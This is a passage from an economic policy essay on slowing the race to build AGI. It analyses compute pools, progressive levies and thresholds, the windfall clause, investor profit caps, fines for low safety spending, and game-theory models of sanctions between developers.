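The number of competitors may determine whether extra compute makes the outcome safer. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward. With few firms, it also lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives, but above a critical number of firms it raises that risk.

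The critical number is the number of firms at which they stop expecting to gain from AGI. Suppose, as an invented example, that the prize is worth $100 billion, a catastrophe would cost each firm $50 billion, and the chance of one is 20%. With three equal firms, each expects to win about $26.7 billion and lose $10 billion, for a net gain of $16.7 billion. With ten, each expects to win only $8 billion and still lose $10 billion. All ten would be better off if nobody built AGI, but a firm that dropped out would give up its $8 billion and still face most of the danger, so each keeps racing. Dziuda gives this explanation in UChicago Harris (2026), an article from the university where she and Bueno de Mesquita work.

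One interpretation, which is not the paper's own derivation, is that the change of sign depends on what a firm gives up by winning today. If the race is likely to turn out well for the firm, staying in it is valuable, and extra resources add to that value by bringing the result closer. The firm then has less reason to rush and can put more into safety. If the race is likely to turn out badly, extra resources bring that result closer, and the firm puts more into speed because its best hope is to win.

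A pool that raises everyone's compute would therefore speed up AGI however many members it had, but might make AGI safer only if it had few. Nobody knows the critical number for real AI firms. By a rough estimate from Gan's race model, the takeoff period would shorten from 18 months to about 17 if each lab had 20% more compute and divided it as before. The change is small because research speed in that model grows only with the square root of compute.

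A pool could also add a competitor to the race by giving a small developer enough compute to reach the frontier. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same resources among more firms increases both speed and risk. Dziuda suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. That would leave fewer developers with power over the technology, a drawback that the calculation of speed and risk does not include.

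*Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race*, a web essay that has not been peer reviewed, proposes charging labs a fee when they share compute. The fee would equal the expected harm from the resulting speed-up and would fund AI safety research. In the essay's own model, the scheme fails if too much of that research also advances capabilities.

### Requiring every lab to do more safety research

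A rule could instead require each lab to use a certain share of its compute for safety. Gan tested this in the three-lab race, whose baseline is the first row of the table.

| Safety share required of every lab | Capability research in the race | Left for customers | Risk of catastrophe in the race | Risk with a common rule on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 31.1% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
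| 25% | 75% | 0 | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% reduces the risk by about 21 percentage points, but the labs respond by moving all the compute they had used to serve customers into capability research. More safety research makes each stage of development less dangerous, so another month of delay prevents less harm than before. Winning the race is still rewarded as much as before, so the labs go faster. If they had kept capability research at 50%, Gan's equations imply that the risk would have fallen to about 46%, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit.

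In this model, the common rule on research, which limits how fast the labs develop, reduces the risk far more on its own than adding safety compute to a race does. With the rule in place, the larger safety share lowers the risk by only another 1.7 points.

Gan's model probably overstates the size of the response, because labs in the model place no value on income from customers. Real labs would not give up all their customers, whose payments help to buy the chips. The 75% figure is also the most a lab could devote to capability research after setting aside 25% for safety. Extra safety compute looks weak because the model assumes that half of all safety learning happens without any dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so a fivefold increase in that share speeds up learning by only 62%. If safety researchers could make better use of the chips,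 the risk would fall by more.

Gan's paper on the allocation of compute shows what extra safety research could do if capability research did not grow in response. In this case, a regulator controls a single lab, holds capability research at 50% and takes the extra safety compute from customers, who lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. With a constant safety share, the same loss to customers would allow an increase in that share from 5% to only about 15%. The regulator instead does more of the safety work early, when its results protect everything that follows, and this reduces the risk from 75% to 51%. That is slightly better than the 25% requirement achieves in the race, but the two cases also differ in timing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of holding capability research constant.

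### Pools that lend compute to outside researchers

Pools can avoid much of the substitution problem by lending to people who do not build frontier models. The largest American example is the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. Government agencies contribute time on public supercomputers, and companies contribute computing credits, access to models and other services. Nvidia initially pledged $30 million of technology, and Microsoft pledged $20 million of cloud credits. Microsoft's pledge alone is twice the size of the AI Safety Fund. OpenAI and Anthropic offered access to their models.

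American researchers and teachers apply by describing their project, and reviewers award a fixed amount of computing time. Universities and non-profit bodies are eligible, as are small companies that hold federal grants. The first call for proposals prioritised safe and trustworthy AI, but the resource also supports medicine, climate science and many other subjects.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, runs a smaller cluster only for safety research. By the organisation's own count, the cluster has supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers, though some of those papers would probably have appeared without it. The Foresight Institute, another non-profit, is opening centres in San Francisco and Berlin that offer grants, office space and local compute.

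| | National AI Research Resource | Center for AI Safety's cluster | Loan to a frontier lab (the example above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Government agencies and companies | A non-profit organisation | Other members of the pool |
| Who receives | American researchers and teachers in many fields | Safety researchers | The lab's own safety team |
| Main check on use | Review of proposals | Review of proposals for their relevance to safety | Inspection of the borrowed chips |
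| What recipients can do with resources they save | Spend them on other research | Spend them on other research | Train stronger models |

A university that gets free computing time can also spend its own budget on something else, but it will probably choose students or equipment, since it isn't developing a frontier model. Reviewers therefore only need to check that the proposed project is worthwhile, and don't need to track how the university uses its other computers. Small companies in the national scheme could shift their own compute to commercial work, but on a far smaller scale than a frontier lab could.

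Giving compute to outside researchers can still intensify the race between frontier labs. The researchers may publish methods that make models more capable, which the labs can then use. The Center for AI Safety reduces this risk by accepting only safety projects, while the national resource accepts a much wider range. A company that donates compute might also reduce its own safety research because it expects outsiders to do the work.

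Outside researchers also can't do all of a lab's safety work. They can develop tests and study publicly downloadable models, but however much compute they have, they usually can't examine the internal workings of an unreleased frontier model. A lab's own safety team can, but lending chips to that team again raises the problem of knowing what the lab does with the chips it already owns.

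## How thresholds and progressive rates distort behaviour

A pool that collects money must set the size at which a developer starts to pay and how fast the rate rises after that. Both choices give developers a reason to change their size, or at least the size they report in their accounts.

### Crossing $10 billion

Suppose any lab with revenue of $10 billion or more must pay 5% of all its revenue into a pool, and smaller labs pay nothing. Lab C, the smallest of the three invented labs, has revenue one dollar below that threshold. If it takes in one dollar more, it owes $500 million. A threshold like this, where the total payment jumps, is called a notch.

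C makes 40 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue, and above the threshold it keeps 35 of those cents. It must therefore add $500 million / 0.35, or about $1.43 billion, of revenue to be as well off as it was just below the threshold.

Now suppose the 5% applies only to revenue above $10 billion. Past that point, C's profit on each additional dollar falls from 40 cents to 35. A threshold like this, where only the marginal rate changes, is called a kink.

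| C's revenue | Change in profit under the notch | Change in profit under the kink |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (just over the line) | −$500 million | 0 |
| $10.5 billion | −$325 million | +$175 million |
| $11.43 billion | 0 | +$500 million |
| $12 billion | +$200 million | +$700 million |

The changes are relative to staying just below $10 billion. For a threshold R, a rate t and a profit margin m, the range in which growth leaves the lab worse off is tR/(m − t) wide, so it is wider when margins are thin. At a margin of 20% the range would be $3.33 billion wide, and a lab with a margin of 5% or less would be worse off above the threshold however much it grew.

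The notch also holds back labs that would have grown well past $11.43 billion, because a company's last sales usually earn less profit than its first. Suppose several labs each make 40 cents of profit on the first dollar of revenue above $10 billion and steadily less on later ones, and each would normally grow until the next dollar earns nothing. Under the notch, a lab that would have stopped anywhere between $10 billion and about $13.3 billion does better to stay below $10 billion. The smallest lab that still crosses the threshold grows to about $12.9 billion, so no lab ends up between $10 billion and that point. Under the kink, a lab that would have reached $13.3 billion reaches about $12.9 billion instead.

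### What rising rates reward

Most proposals with several rates use kinks, where each higher rate applies only to revenue above its threshold. Suppose a schedule charges nothing on the first $10 billion of revenue, 5% on revenue from $10 billion to $50 billion, and 20% on anything above that. Lab A, with $60 billion, owes $2 billion on the middle slice and $2 billion on the top one, or $4 billion in total. Its average rate is 6.7%, but on its next dollar of revenue it pays 20 cents out of the 40 cents of profit that dollar brings in.

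If A splits into two equal firms, each has $30 billion of revenue and owes $1 billion. The split halves the total payment, even though the two firms together sell the same things A did.

| Choice | Total payment one way | Total payment the other way | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays whole, or splits into two equal firms | $4 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| A books all its sales itself, or moves $10 billion of them to an affiliate outside the scheme | $4 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
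| A has $60 billion one year and $40 billion the next, or delays $10 billion of sales to even them out | $5.5 billion | $4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| A and C merge, or stay separate | $6 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| B and C merge, or stay separate | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |

The delay saves A $1.5 billion because it moves $10 billion of sales from a year in which A would pay 20% on them to a year in which it would pay 5%. A could delay the sales by signing a large contract in January instead of December. The schedule also affects who buys whom, as the merger rows show. Payments are $1.5 billion a year higher if C sells itself to A rather than B, so B can afford to outbid A even if C's engineers would be more useful at A.

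Some of these responses change only the companies' accounts. When A books sales through an affiliate, its customers get the same service and only the pool loses money. Other responses change how the companies operate. If A actually splits in two, each half may need its own data centres and safety teams. If A and C abandon a merger that would have produced a better model, the pool loses money and their customers miss out on that model.

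Uneven revenue raises the payment too. A lab that alternates between zero and $60 billion pays nothing one year and $4 billion the next, an average of $2 billion. A lab with a steady $30 billion has the same average revenue but pays $1 billion a year. Similarly, a lab that chooses a product with an even chance of bringing in $60 billion or nothing, over one certain to bring in $30 billion, raises its expected payment from $1 billion to $2 billion. The schedule therefore discourages risky research, such as trying to design new drugs, and also discourages labs from risking the whole company on being first.

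All of these effects follow from the average rate rising with revenue. If a schedule starts at zero and has rising marginal rates, the payment T(R) on revenue R satisfies T(x + y) ≥ T(x) + T(y), so merging never reduces two firms' total payment. A cap on payments has the opposite effect. Two members of the chipmakers' consortium SEMATECH with sales of $1.5 billion each would have paid dues of $15 million each, but only $15 million in total if they had merged.

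### Counting firms below the line

A cluster of firms just below a threshold, called bunching, shows that firms adjust to it. Without the threshold's effect, the number of firms would change smoothly across that point. Economists estimate this smooth curve from firms farther away, then count how many more firms than expected are just below the threshold and how many fewer are above it.

Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, applied this to the tax records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. Each bracket's rate applied to the taxpayer's whole income, so every bracket began with a notch. The incomes of self-employed people bunched sharply just below every notch, leaving a gap just above it. Wage earners did the same in smaller numbers.

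Just above each notch was a range of incomes in which a taxpayer could have had more money after tax, and more free time, by earning less. Nobody who understood the rules and could easily change their income would have stayed there. But about 90% of the wage earners and 50 to 80% of the self-employed in these ranges did not respond. Kleven and Waseem used these shares to measure frictions, such as not knowing the rules or being unable to change one's hours. If only one wage earner in ten was able to respond, bunching without frictions would have been ten times as large for wage earners, and two to five times as large for the self-employed. This correction is the main advance in their method, which they later published in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*.

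The taxpayers' underlying sensitivity to tax rates was small. For the self-employed, the estimates imply that people who could keep 10% more of each extra rupee would earn only about 1 to 3% more. The bunching was large because the notches were severe. Lab C faces a similar incentive when it grows from just under $10 billion to $10.5 billion, since it earns an extra $200 million but pays $525 million.

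A 2008 reform let wage earners choose between the old schedule and a new one without jumps, which in effect replaced each notch with kinks at other incomes. Bunching at the old notches disappeared, and any bunching at the new kinks was too small to distinguish from chance.

Kleven and Waseem also found people relabelling their income. If more than half of a person's income came from self-employment, the law taxed them as self-employed, at much higher rates than wage earners paid. Unusually many people reported a share just under half. An AI company that sells both models and cloud services could similarly relabel its revenue if a scheme charged for only one of them.

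These results come from individuals, and most AI developers would probably respond more fully. People with more experience of filing returns were less likely to stay in the ranges where they lost money, and a large company has a finance department to find such ranges. But a company can't choose its revenue as precisely as a shopkeeper can choose what to report.

The best-known evidence on firms is from France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees. Firms that reach this size must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a sharp drop in the number of firms between 49 and 50 employees. The United States has no such drop at 50.

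Measuring only the bunching would miss much of the effect, because the rules also make firms far above the threshold smaller. The number of firms normally falls with size in a regular pattern known as a power law. In France the pattern resumed above the threshold but at a lower level. Garicano and his co-authors used this shift and a model of how managers choose the size of their firms to estimate that the rules cost about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of national income, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These totals depend much more on the model than the drop at 50 employees does.

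Small firms gained in the model because the rules reduced larger firms' demand for workers, which lowered wages. A levy on the largest AI labs might help small developers in the same way if it led those labs to hire fewer engineers.

Companies may also react more strongly to a kink than the change in rate warrants if they misunderstand it. According to *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, a study of South African tax records, people and firms appear to treat the point where tax first becomes payable as if it were a notch. Lab C might likewise hesitate to go past $10 billion even if it owed only 5 cents on the next dollar.

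### The windfall clause's brackets

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the windfall clause to avoid notches. They warned that if the total obligation jumped at some level of profit, firms approaching that level would have a clear motive to keep profits down, for example by making unnecessary capital investments. In their $5 trillion example, the 20% bracket begins at $2.68 trillion. If the 20% rate had applied to all the firm's profits once they reached that level, the payment would have jumped from $24 billion to $536 billion, and the firm would have needed another $640 billion of profit to make up the difference.

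When these brackets were published, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned more than 0.1% of world output, where the zero bracket ends. Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output. Large technology companies have since reached the second bracket. Alphabet reported pre-tax income of about $120 billion for 2024, slightly more than 0.1% of that year's world output, so it would have owed 1% of the excess. No company has come near the 20% bracket.

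A firm can still reduce its payment by splitting, even if the total rises smoothly with profit. The firm with $5 trillion of profit owes $488 billion, but two firms with $2.5 trillion each would both stay below the 20% bracket and together owe about $45 billion, over 90% less. The proposal therefore counts a signatory's profits together with those of its subsidiaries, and can extend this to other affiliates. Two companies that had fully separated and had different owners would still be counted separately.

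A firm might instead sell its most valuable AI system to a company that had not signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this would rarely pay, because the sale price would count as profit. Suppose the system is worth $3 trillion and the clause takes two-thirds of that, a deliberately simplified rate, leaving shareholders $1 trillion. If the firm sells for $2 trillion, the clause takes two-thirds of the proceeds and shareholders get only $667 billion. The sale makes sense only at $3 trillion or more, and then the clause's beneficiaries lose nothing. This protection depends on the clause taking a share of profit. Under a levy on revenue, the firm could sell the system and owe almost nothing on the sale, because companies don't usually count the sale of a business as revenue.

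Some critics think a 50% top rate is far too mild for a company that earns a tenth of the world's output, while others argue that even 50% would stop useful investment. Suppose a data centre returns 20% a year before tax. After a 25% corporate tax and a 50% donation, the owners keep 5% if the company cannot deduct the donation, and 7.5% if it can. Many investors would put their money elsewhere. With a 90% top rate, the return would be 1.5% after the deduction. Without the deduction, tax and donation together would take $1.15 from each extra dollar of profit, so anyone who wants much steeper brackets has to settle first whether donations are deductible.

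The same critics think O'Keefe and colleagues answered the wrong objection to corporate taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to a progressive corporate tax and consider the view that the best rate for such a tax is zero, mainly because some shareholders are not rich and workers bear part of the cost. They reply that companies are fewer and easier to sign up than wealthy individuals. But a better-known argument for a zero rate is about growth. Kenneth Judd (1985) and Christophe Chamley (1986) showed in formal models that a permanent tax on the return to capital can discourage so much investment that even workers would be better off without it in the long run. Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning (2020) later showed that this conclusion often fails in the same models, which weakens the objection, but the data-centre example doesn't depend on it.

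O'Keefe and colleagues reply that windfall profits are so unlikely that the clause hardly affects what firms do today. They add that losing some innovation would be acceptable when much of the danger falls on the public. The first argument holds only while a windfall remains unlikely.

In their other reply, defenders of the clause compare it to a fuel tax that pays for roads. Fuel use is only a rough measure of how much a vehicle wears out the road, but the two rise together. Profit does not harm anyone by itself, so the comparison depends on a link between profit and danger. A company earning 1% of the world's output from AI has probably built something powerful enough to be dangerous. But making the system safer does not reduce the payment, just as a fuel tax gives drivers no reason to choose tyres that spare the road.

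### Caps on investors' profits

A profit cap is the steepest progressive schedule possible, with a marginal rate of zero up to the cap and 100% above it. OpenAI introduced one in 2019, when it began taking money from investors. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in. Anything more would go to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Later investors reportedly accepted lower caps. OpenAI said the arrangement would share the gains widely and encourage investors and employees to balance commercial aims with safety.

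The caps appear to be gone. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, it said that all its shareholders now owned ordinary stock whose value grows with the company's success. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026), a law review article, takes this as a sign that OpenAI removed or changed the caps, and reports that investors had pressed for their removal. Investors would have had little reason to do so if the caps had been too high to matter.

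While a cap is in force, an investor can profit in other ways. Deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023, according to figures Weiss cites. Such investors often want early access to technology, or customers for their own products. In a survey of 79 corporate investment arms, only 11% put financial returns ahead of these strategic goals.

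A cap on an investor's return from its shares in a lab can leave out much of what the investor earns from that lab, as Microsoft's position shows. The press reported that the return on its first $1 billion in OpenAI was capped at 20 times the investment, or $20 billion. OpenAI later agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. At a hypothetical profit of 20 cents on the dollar, Microsoft would earn $50 billion from those sales, which a cap on its shares would not limit. An investor that sells compute to a lab also gains when the lab trains larger models, whatever happens to its shares.

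Caps can also change how much risk an investor will accept. In an example from Weiss, two shareholders each own half of a startup worth $100 million. A new safety feature has an even chance of raising its value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million, so on average it adds $5 million. The shareholder without a cap expects to gain $2.5 million and supports the feature. The table shows how the feature affects the shareholder with a cap.

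| Cap on the shareholder's payout | Payout if the feature fails | Payout if it succeeds | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | 0 |
| $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | −$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $45 million | $60 million | +$2.5 million |

With a $50 million cap, the shareholder bears the loss if the feature fails and gets none of the gain if it succeeds. A very low cap makes the shareholder indifferent to the outcome, and a very high one leaves the shareholder's incentives unchanged.

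Weiss concludes that a cap near the expected payout can turn investors against safety measures that would have been profitable. But this result depends on the safety feature being the risky choice. Suppose the startup could instead release an untested product early, with an even chance of raising its value to $140 million or cutting it to $70 million. The uncapped shareholder would gain $2.5 million on average, while the one with the $50 million cap would lose $7.5 million. In a race, the early release is often the risky choice, and the same cap would then favour caution.

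### Legal thresholds for AI developers

AI laws already contain thresholds, but crossing them triggers duties rather than a payment. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure compute. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year have additional duties, including publishing a safety framework. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses similar thresholds. Bills introduced in Illinois instead set the threshold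 at $100 million of a developer's spending on compute.

These thresholds are notches, because a developer that crosses one takes on all the duties at once. The added cost is probably small relative to a frontier lab's revenue. Suppose California's extra duties cost $20 million a year. A lab with a 40% margin would recover that with $50 million of additional sales, so only labs with revenue between $500 million and $550 million would have been better off staying below the threshold. A lab whose revenue triples every year would pass through that range in about a month. French firms, by contrast, may stay near 50 employees for years.

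California counts affiliates' revenue toward its threshold, so a lab cannot stay below it by dividing sales among subsidiaries. Compute thresholds are easier to avoid. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) lists possible tactics under the EU Act, including using a large model to train a smaller one that stays below the threshold. The European Commission can also designate models that used less compute, which makes such tactics less rewarding. A threshold in dollars becomes looser as chips get cheaper, because $100 million then buys more compute and a developer can train more powerful models without reaching the threshold.

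A brief search of research papers found no study that tests whether AI developers have held down revenue or training compute to stay below these thresholds. This is weak evidence that they haven't, because the laws are recent, many developers don't publish their revenue or compute, and the method used in Pakistan and France needs thousands of taxpayers or firms near the threshold. If one of five labs had revenue just below $500 million, nobody could tell from that figure alone whether the law was the reason.

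Training compute can also fall for commercial reasons, so a developer whose model is below a threshold may not have been trying to avoid it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, and attributed the change to the quick gains OpenAI could get from further training of a smaller model.

### When discouraging growth is the aim

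Some lost growth may be the purpose of a scheme meant to slow a race, although tax economists usually treat it as a drawback of raising money. Suppose that, under the schedule of 0%, 5% and 20%, winning the race would bring any of the three labs an extra $100 billion of yearly revenue and $40 billion of profit.

| Winner | Revenue before and after | Extra payment | Share of the extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|
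| A | $60 billion to $160 billion | $20 billion | 50% |
| B | $30 billion to $130 billion | $17 billion | 43% |
| C | $10 billion to $110 billion | $14 billion | 35% |

The levy takes a third to a half of the prize. In the race models, a smaller prize gives labs less reason to hurry, provided the payment also narrows the gap between winning and losing.

But the same 20% applies to ordinary products. Suppose A could sell a tutoring service that would bring in $5 billion a year at a 15% margin. A would make $750 million in profit but owe $1 billion, so it would not offer the service, even though the service would help students and has little to do with the race. B would owe only $250 million on the same service and might offer it instead. Customers lose less if another lab can do the work nearly as well.

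If the pool exists to support people who lose their jobs to AI, dropping the tutoring service is a distortion, and so is any slowdown at A that reduces what the pool collects. If it exists to slow the race, the smaller prize is the intended effect, but losing the tutoring service is still undesirable. If a scheme has both aims, the rate that slows the race most may raise less money than a lower rate.

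The table also shows that the schedule takes more of the prize from A than from C. This reduces A's incentive to hurry more than C's, so C may catch up. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead makes the winner less careful, which could offset part of the benefit. A flat rate would take the same share of the prize from every lab, but it would also charge C on the $10 billion it earns now.

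Starting the high rate at a higher threshold would spare more ordinary products. If the levy began at $100 billion with a rate of 33%, it would still take about $20 billion of A's prize, and A could offer the tutoring service without paying any levy. But C would pay only about $3 billion if it won, which would widen the gap between the labs. And once A reached $100 billion through ordinary growth, it would keep only 7 of the 40 cents it makes on the next dollar of revenue, so it would have good reason to stop growing or split in two.

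## Penalties for low safety spending, and pools that share losses

A rule could set a minimum safety share, the fraction of a developer's spending that goes to safety work, and fine any developer that falls below it, instead of charging developers according to their size. The effect depends heavily on how the fine grows with the shortfall.

### Three ways to fine a lab

Suppose two labs each spend $10 billion a year on research, and the rule requires them to spend 10% of it on safety. Without the rule, one lab would spend 9% and the other 2%. Moving money from capability research to safety lowers a lab's profit, and each additional percentage point costs more than the last because the lab has to give up better projects. If the loss is $10 million times the square of the number of percentage points moved, complying would cost the first lab $10 million and the second $640 million.

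The lab that spends 2% on safety would owe $400 million under each of the three fines in the table if it changed nothing. The flat fine is $400 million for any shortfall, and the proportional fine is $50 million per percentage point of shortfall. The rising fine is $6.25 million times the square of the shortfall in percentage points.

| Type of fine | Lab that would choose 9% | Fine it pays | Lab that would choose 2% | Fine it pays |
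|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Rises to 10% | 0 | Stays at 2% | $400 million |
| Proportional | Rises to 10% | 0 | Rises to 4.5% | $275 million |
| Rising | Rises to 9.4% | $2 million | Rises to 5.1% | $151 million |

Under the flat fine, the lab at 2% pays the $400 million because that is cheaper than complying. It then has no reason to spend even slightly more on safety, since it would owe the same at 9.9% as at 2%. A flat fine is a notch, meaning that the amount owed jumps at a threshold, and in this example any lab that would otherwise choose less than about 3.7% pays the fine rather than comply. A fine above $640 million would make the lab at 2% comply, but a regulator doesn't know a lab's costs, and a fine that large would also apply to a lab that missed the target through an accounting error.

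The proportional fine falls by $50 million for every extra point, so the lab at 2% improves until the next point would cost it more than that. The rising fine pushes this lab further, because the first extra point saves it $94 million. But the last fraction of a point saves almost nothing, so the lab that would have chosen 9% stops at 9.4% and pays a small fine. Combining the two types helps. With a charge of $20 million a point plus a smaller rising part, set so that the lab at 2% still faces a $400 million fine, the lab that would have chosen 9% reaches 10% and the lab at 2% reaches 4.9%.

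Capping the fine can bring back the problem of giving up. If the proportional fine is capped at $200 million, the lab at 2% pays it and changes nothing. A lab can also raise its safety share without doing more safety work. For example, a lab that spends $900 million of its $10 billion budget on safety would go from 9% to 10% if a partner outside the scheme paid for $1 billion of its capability research.

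### Sanctions and rewards in a race

Labs may not calculate the cheapest response to a rule this precisely. In evolutionary game theory, players instead tend to copy others who earn more. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to a model of a technology race in which pairs of developers from a population of 100 compete.

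In each round, two developers each play safe or unsafe. Safe play costs c and advances a developer by one step, while unsafe play costs nothing and advances it by s steps. The developers split a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. The first to complete W steps wins a prize B, which they share if they tie. With probability p_r, a developer that wins by unsafe play has a disaster and loses everything it earned.

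Han and colleagues mostly used b = 4, c = 1, W = 100 and B = 10,000. With s = 1.5, two safe developers finish in 100 rounds and each receives half the prize, or 50 a round. Adding 2 from the market and subtracting the safety cost of 1 gives 51. Two unsafe developers finish in 67 rounds, so each one's half of the prize is worth 75 a round. Adding 2 from the market gives 77, so each one's expected payoff is 77 times the chance of avoiding disaster. The table gives the payoff per round at three levels of risk.

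| Developer's play and its rival's | Disaster risk 20% | Disaster risk 60% | Disaster risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Safe against unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe against safe | 122 | 61 | 15 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 62 | 31 | 8 |

At a risk of 60%, unsafe play earns more whatever the rival does, but two unsafe developers earn less than two safe ones. Unsafe play spreads against the group's interest when the risk is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), here 33% to 78%. Safe play spreads without help at higher risks. Unsafe play also spreads at lower risks, but there it gives the group a higher payoff.

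Han and colleagues then added developers that always play safe and slow down an unsafe rival, though this also slows them down. In practice, they might report the rival's misconduct to the authorities or refuse to collaborate with it. Suppose a sanction cuts the rival's speed by 1, to 0.5, and the sanctioner's by 0.3, to 0.7. The sanctioner then wins the race.

A sanction can help even if the sanctioner loses as much as its target. If each side loses 1, the sanctioner stops altogether and the rival still wins, but only after 198 rounds. At a risk of 60%, this reduces the unsafe developer's payoff from 61 to about 22 a round. Sanctioning then tends to spread among unsafe developers once the risk is above about 60%, whereas safe play without sanctions needs a risk of 78%. But when nobody plays unsafe, safe developers that never sanction earn as much as those that do, so non-sanctioners can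 become common, and unsafe play can then return.

A reward speeds up a safe partner but slows the developer that gives it. It makes safe play spread more easily only if it speeds up the partner more than it slows the giver. A reward that speeds up the partner by 3 and slows the giver by 1.5 lowers the risk needed for safe play to spread from 78% to 44%. Developers that give rewards stay rare, because safe developers that only receive them earn more. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, sanctions reduce unsafe play at least as well as rewards, except when a reward slows the giver a lot but speeds up the partner by much more.

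Sanctions can also suppress unsafe development that would benefit the group. At a risk of 20%, two unsafe developers each earn 62 a round, while two safe ones each earn 51. If sanctions hurt their targets a lot and the sanctioners only a little, sanctioners still beat unsafe developers and take over the population, and the average payoff falls to 51. Rewards do not have this effect, so Han and colleagues consider them the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is. They prefer sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

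This finding of over-regulation depends on how the model counts gains and losses. At a risk of 20%, two unsafe developers expect to collect less of the prize in total than two safe ones, and their payoff is higher only because the model divides their winnings by fewer rounds. In the model, a disaster also harms only the developer that caused it. If it harmed the public as well, unsafe play would be desirable in fewer cases, perhaps none.

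The model's sanctions slow developers down, whereas fines take money. Its payoffs suggest that at a risk of 60%, each unsafe developer would have to be fined about 20 per round before safe play began to spread. That is five times what the whole market earns in a round, because the prize is much larger than the income earned along the way. This is an inference from the model, and a population of 100 imitators is not much like a few large labs. But it suggests that a fine set as a percentage of current revenue could be far too small if labs are racing for a much larger prize.

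### Punishing only those who promised

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, the same group (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) later modeled a race in which developers can promise beforehand to play safe. The promise takes effect only if both developers make it. Only a developer that breaks it faces a sanction, so one that refuses to promise can take risks without punishment.

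When the risk was low, most developers refused to promise and took risks openly, which was also best for the group. At intermediate risks, the most common strategy was to promise, keep the promise and punish anyone who broke theirs. These developers played unsafe against rivals that would not promise, so a rival gained no advantage over them by refusing. At high risks, developers played safe without needing promises. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the sanctions. When punishing others reduced the punisher's own payoff too much, however, some developers promised and then cheated.

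*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes a further extension in which some developers influence many others and most influence only a few. In this version, the conflict between individual and group interests was much weaker, so there was less need for regulation.

Han and colleagues argue that ordinary contracts could enforce such promises, whereas the windfall clause would need considerable new legal infrastructure. But in their model, a developer can see whether its partner played safe in the previous round. A real contract would have to define safe play and specify who checks for it.

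### How a fine can reward the wrong work

A lab can raise its safety share by relabelling work it already does, even though the share looks easier to check than safe play. For example, making a coding assistant follow instructions more reliably improves the product and also makes the model less likely to delete a customer's files. If the lab at 2% already spends $800 million on such work, it could classify all of it as safety research and report a share of 10%. It would then owe no fine under any of the three schedules, but its models would be no safer. The rising fine gives this lab the strongest reason of the three to relabel its first $100 million.

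Even honest accounts would leave the problem that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and doing more of one makes the others harder. If the employer can measure only one task and pays more for it, the worker shifts effort to it from the others. Teachers paid according to test scores, for example, may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

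For an AI lab, the measured task might be spending on safety research, and the unmeasured one might be delaying a release to fix the problems the research finds. Both put the lab at a disadvantage against its rivals. Suppose the lab is willing to give up $100 million a year for safety and divides it equally between the two. Suppose also that its safety level is the square root of the product of the two amounts, since research is of little use if nobody acts on it. The safety level is then 50. If a fine on low research spending leads the lab to put $80 million into research and only $20 million into delay, the safety level falls to 40, even though measured spending has risen by 60%.

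Holmström and Milgrom showed that a weak incentive, or none, can be best when people would do some of the unmeasured work without being paid for it. This argument matters most for a lab that already takes unmeasured precautions, such as delaying a release. If a lab never delays releases, a fine for low safety spending can hardly make it less careful in that respect.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute to alignment, which is work on making AI systems follow human intentions. This is the best-known attempt by a lab to commit itself to spending a set share of its resources on safety. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI called its new Superalignment team its main research bet, but it promised the compute to the alignment problem as a whole and expected many other teams to contribute. Read literally, the pledge allowed OpenAI to count the compute those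 teams used for alignment toward the 20%.

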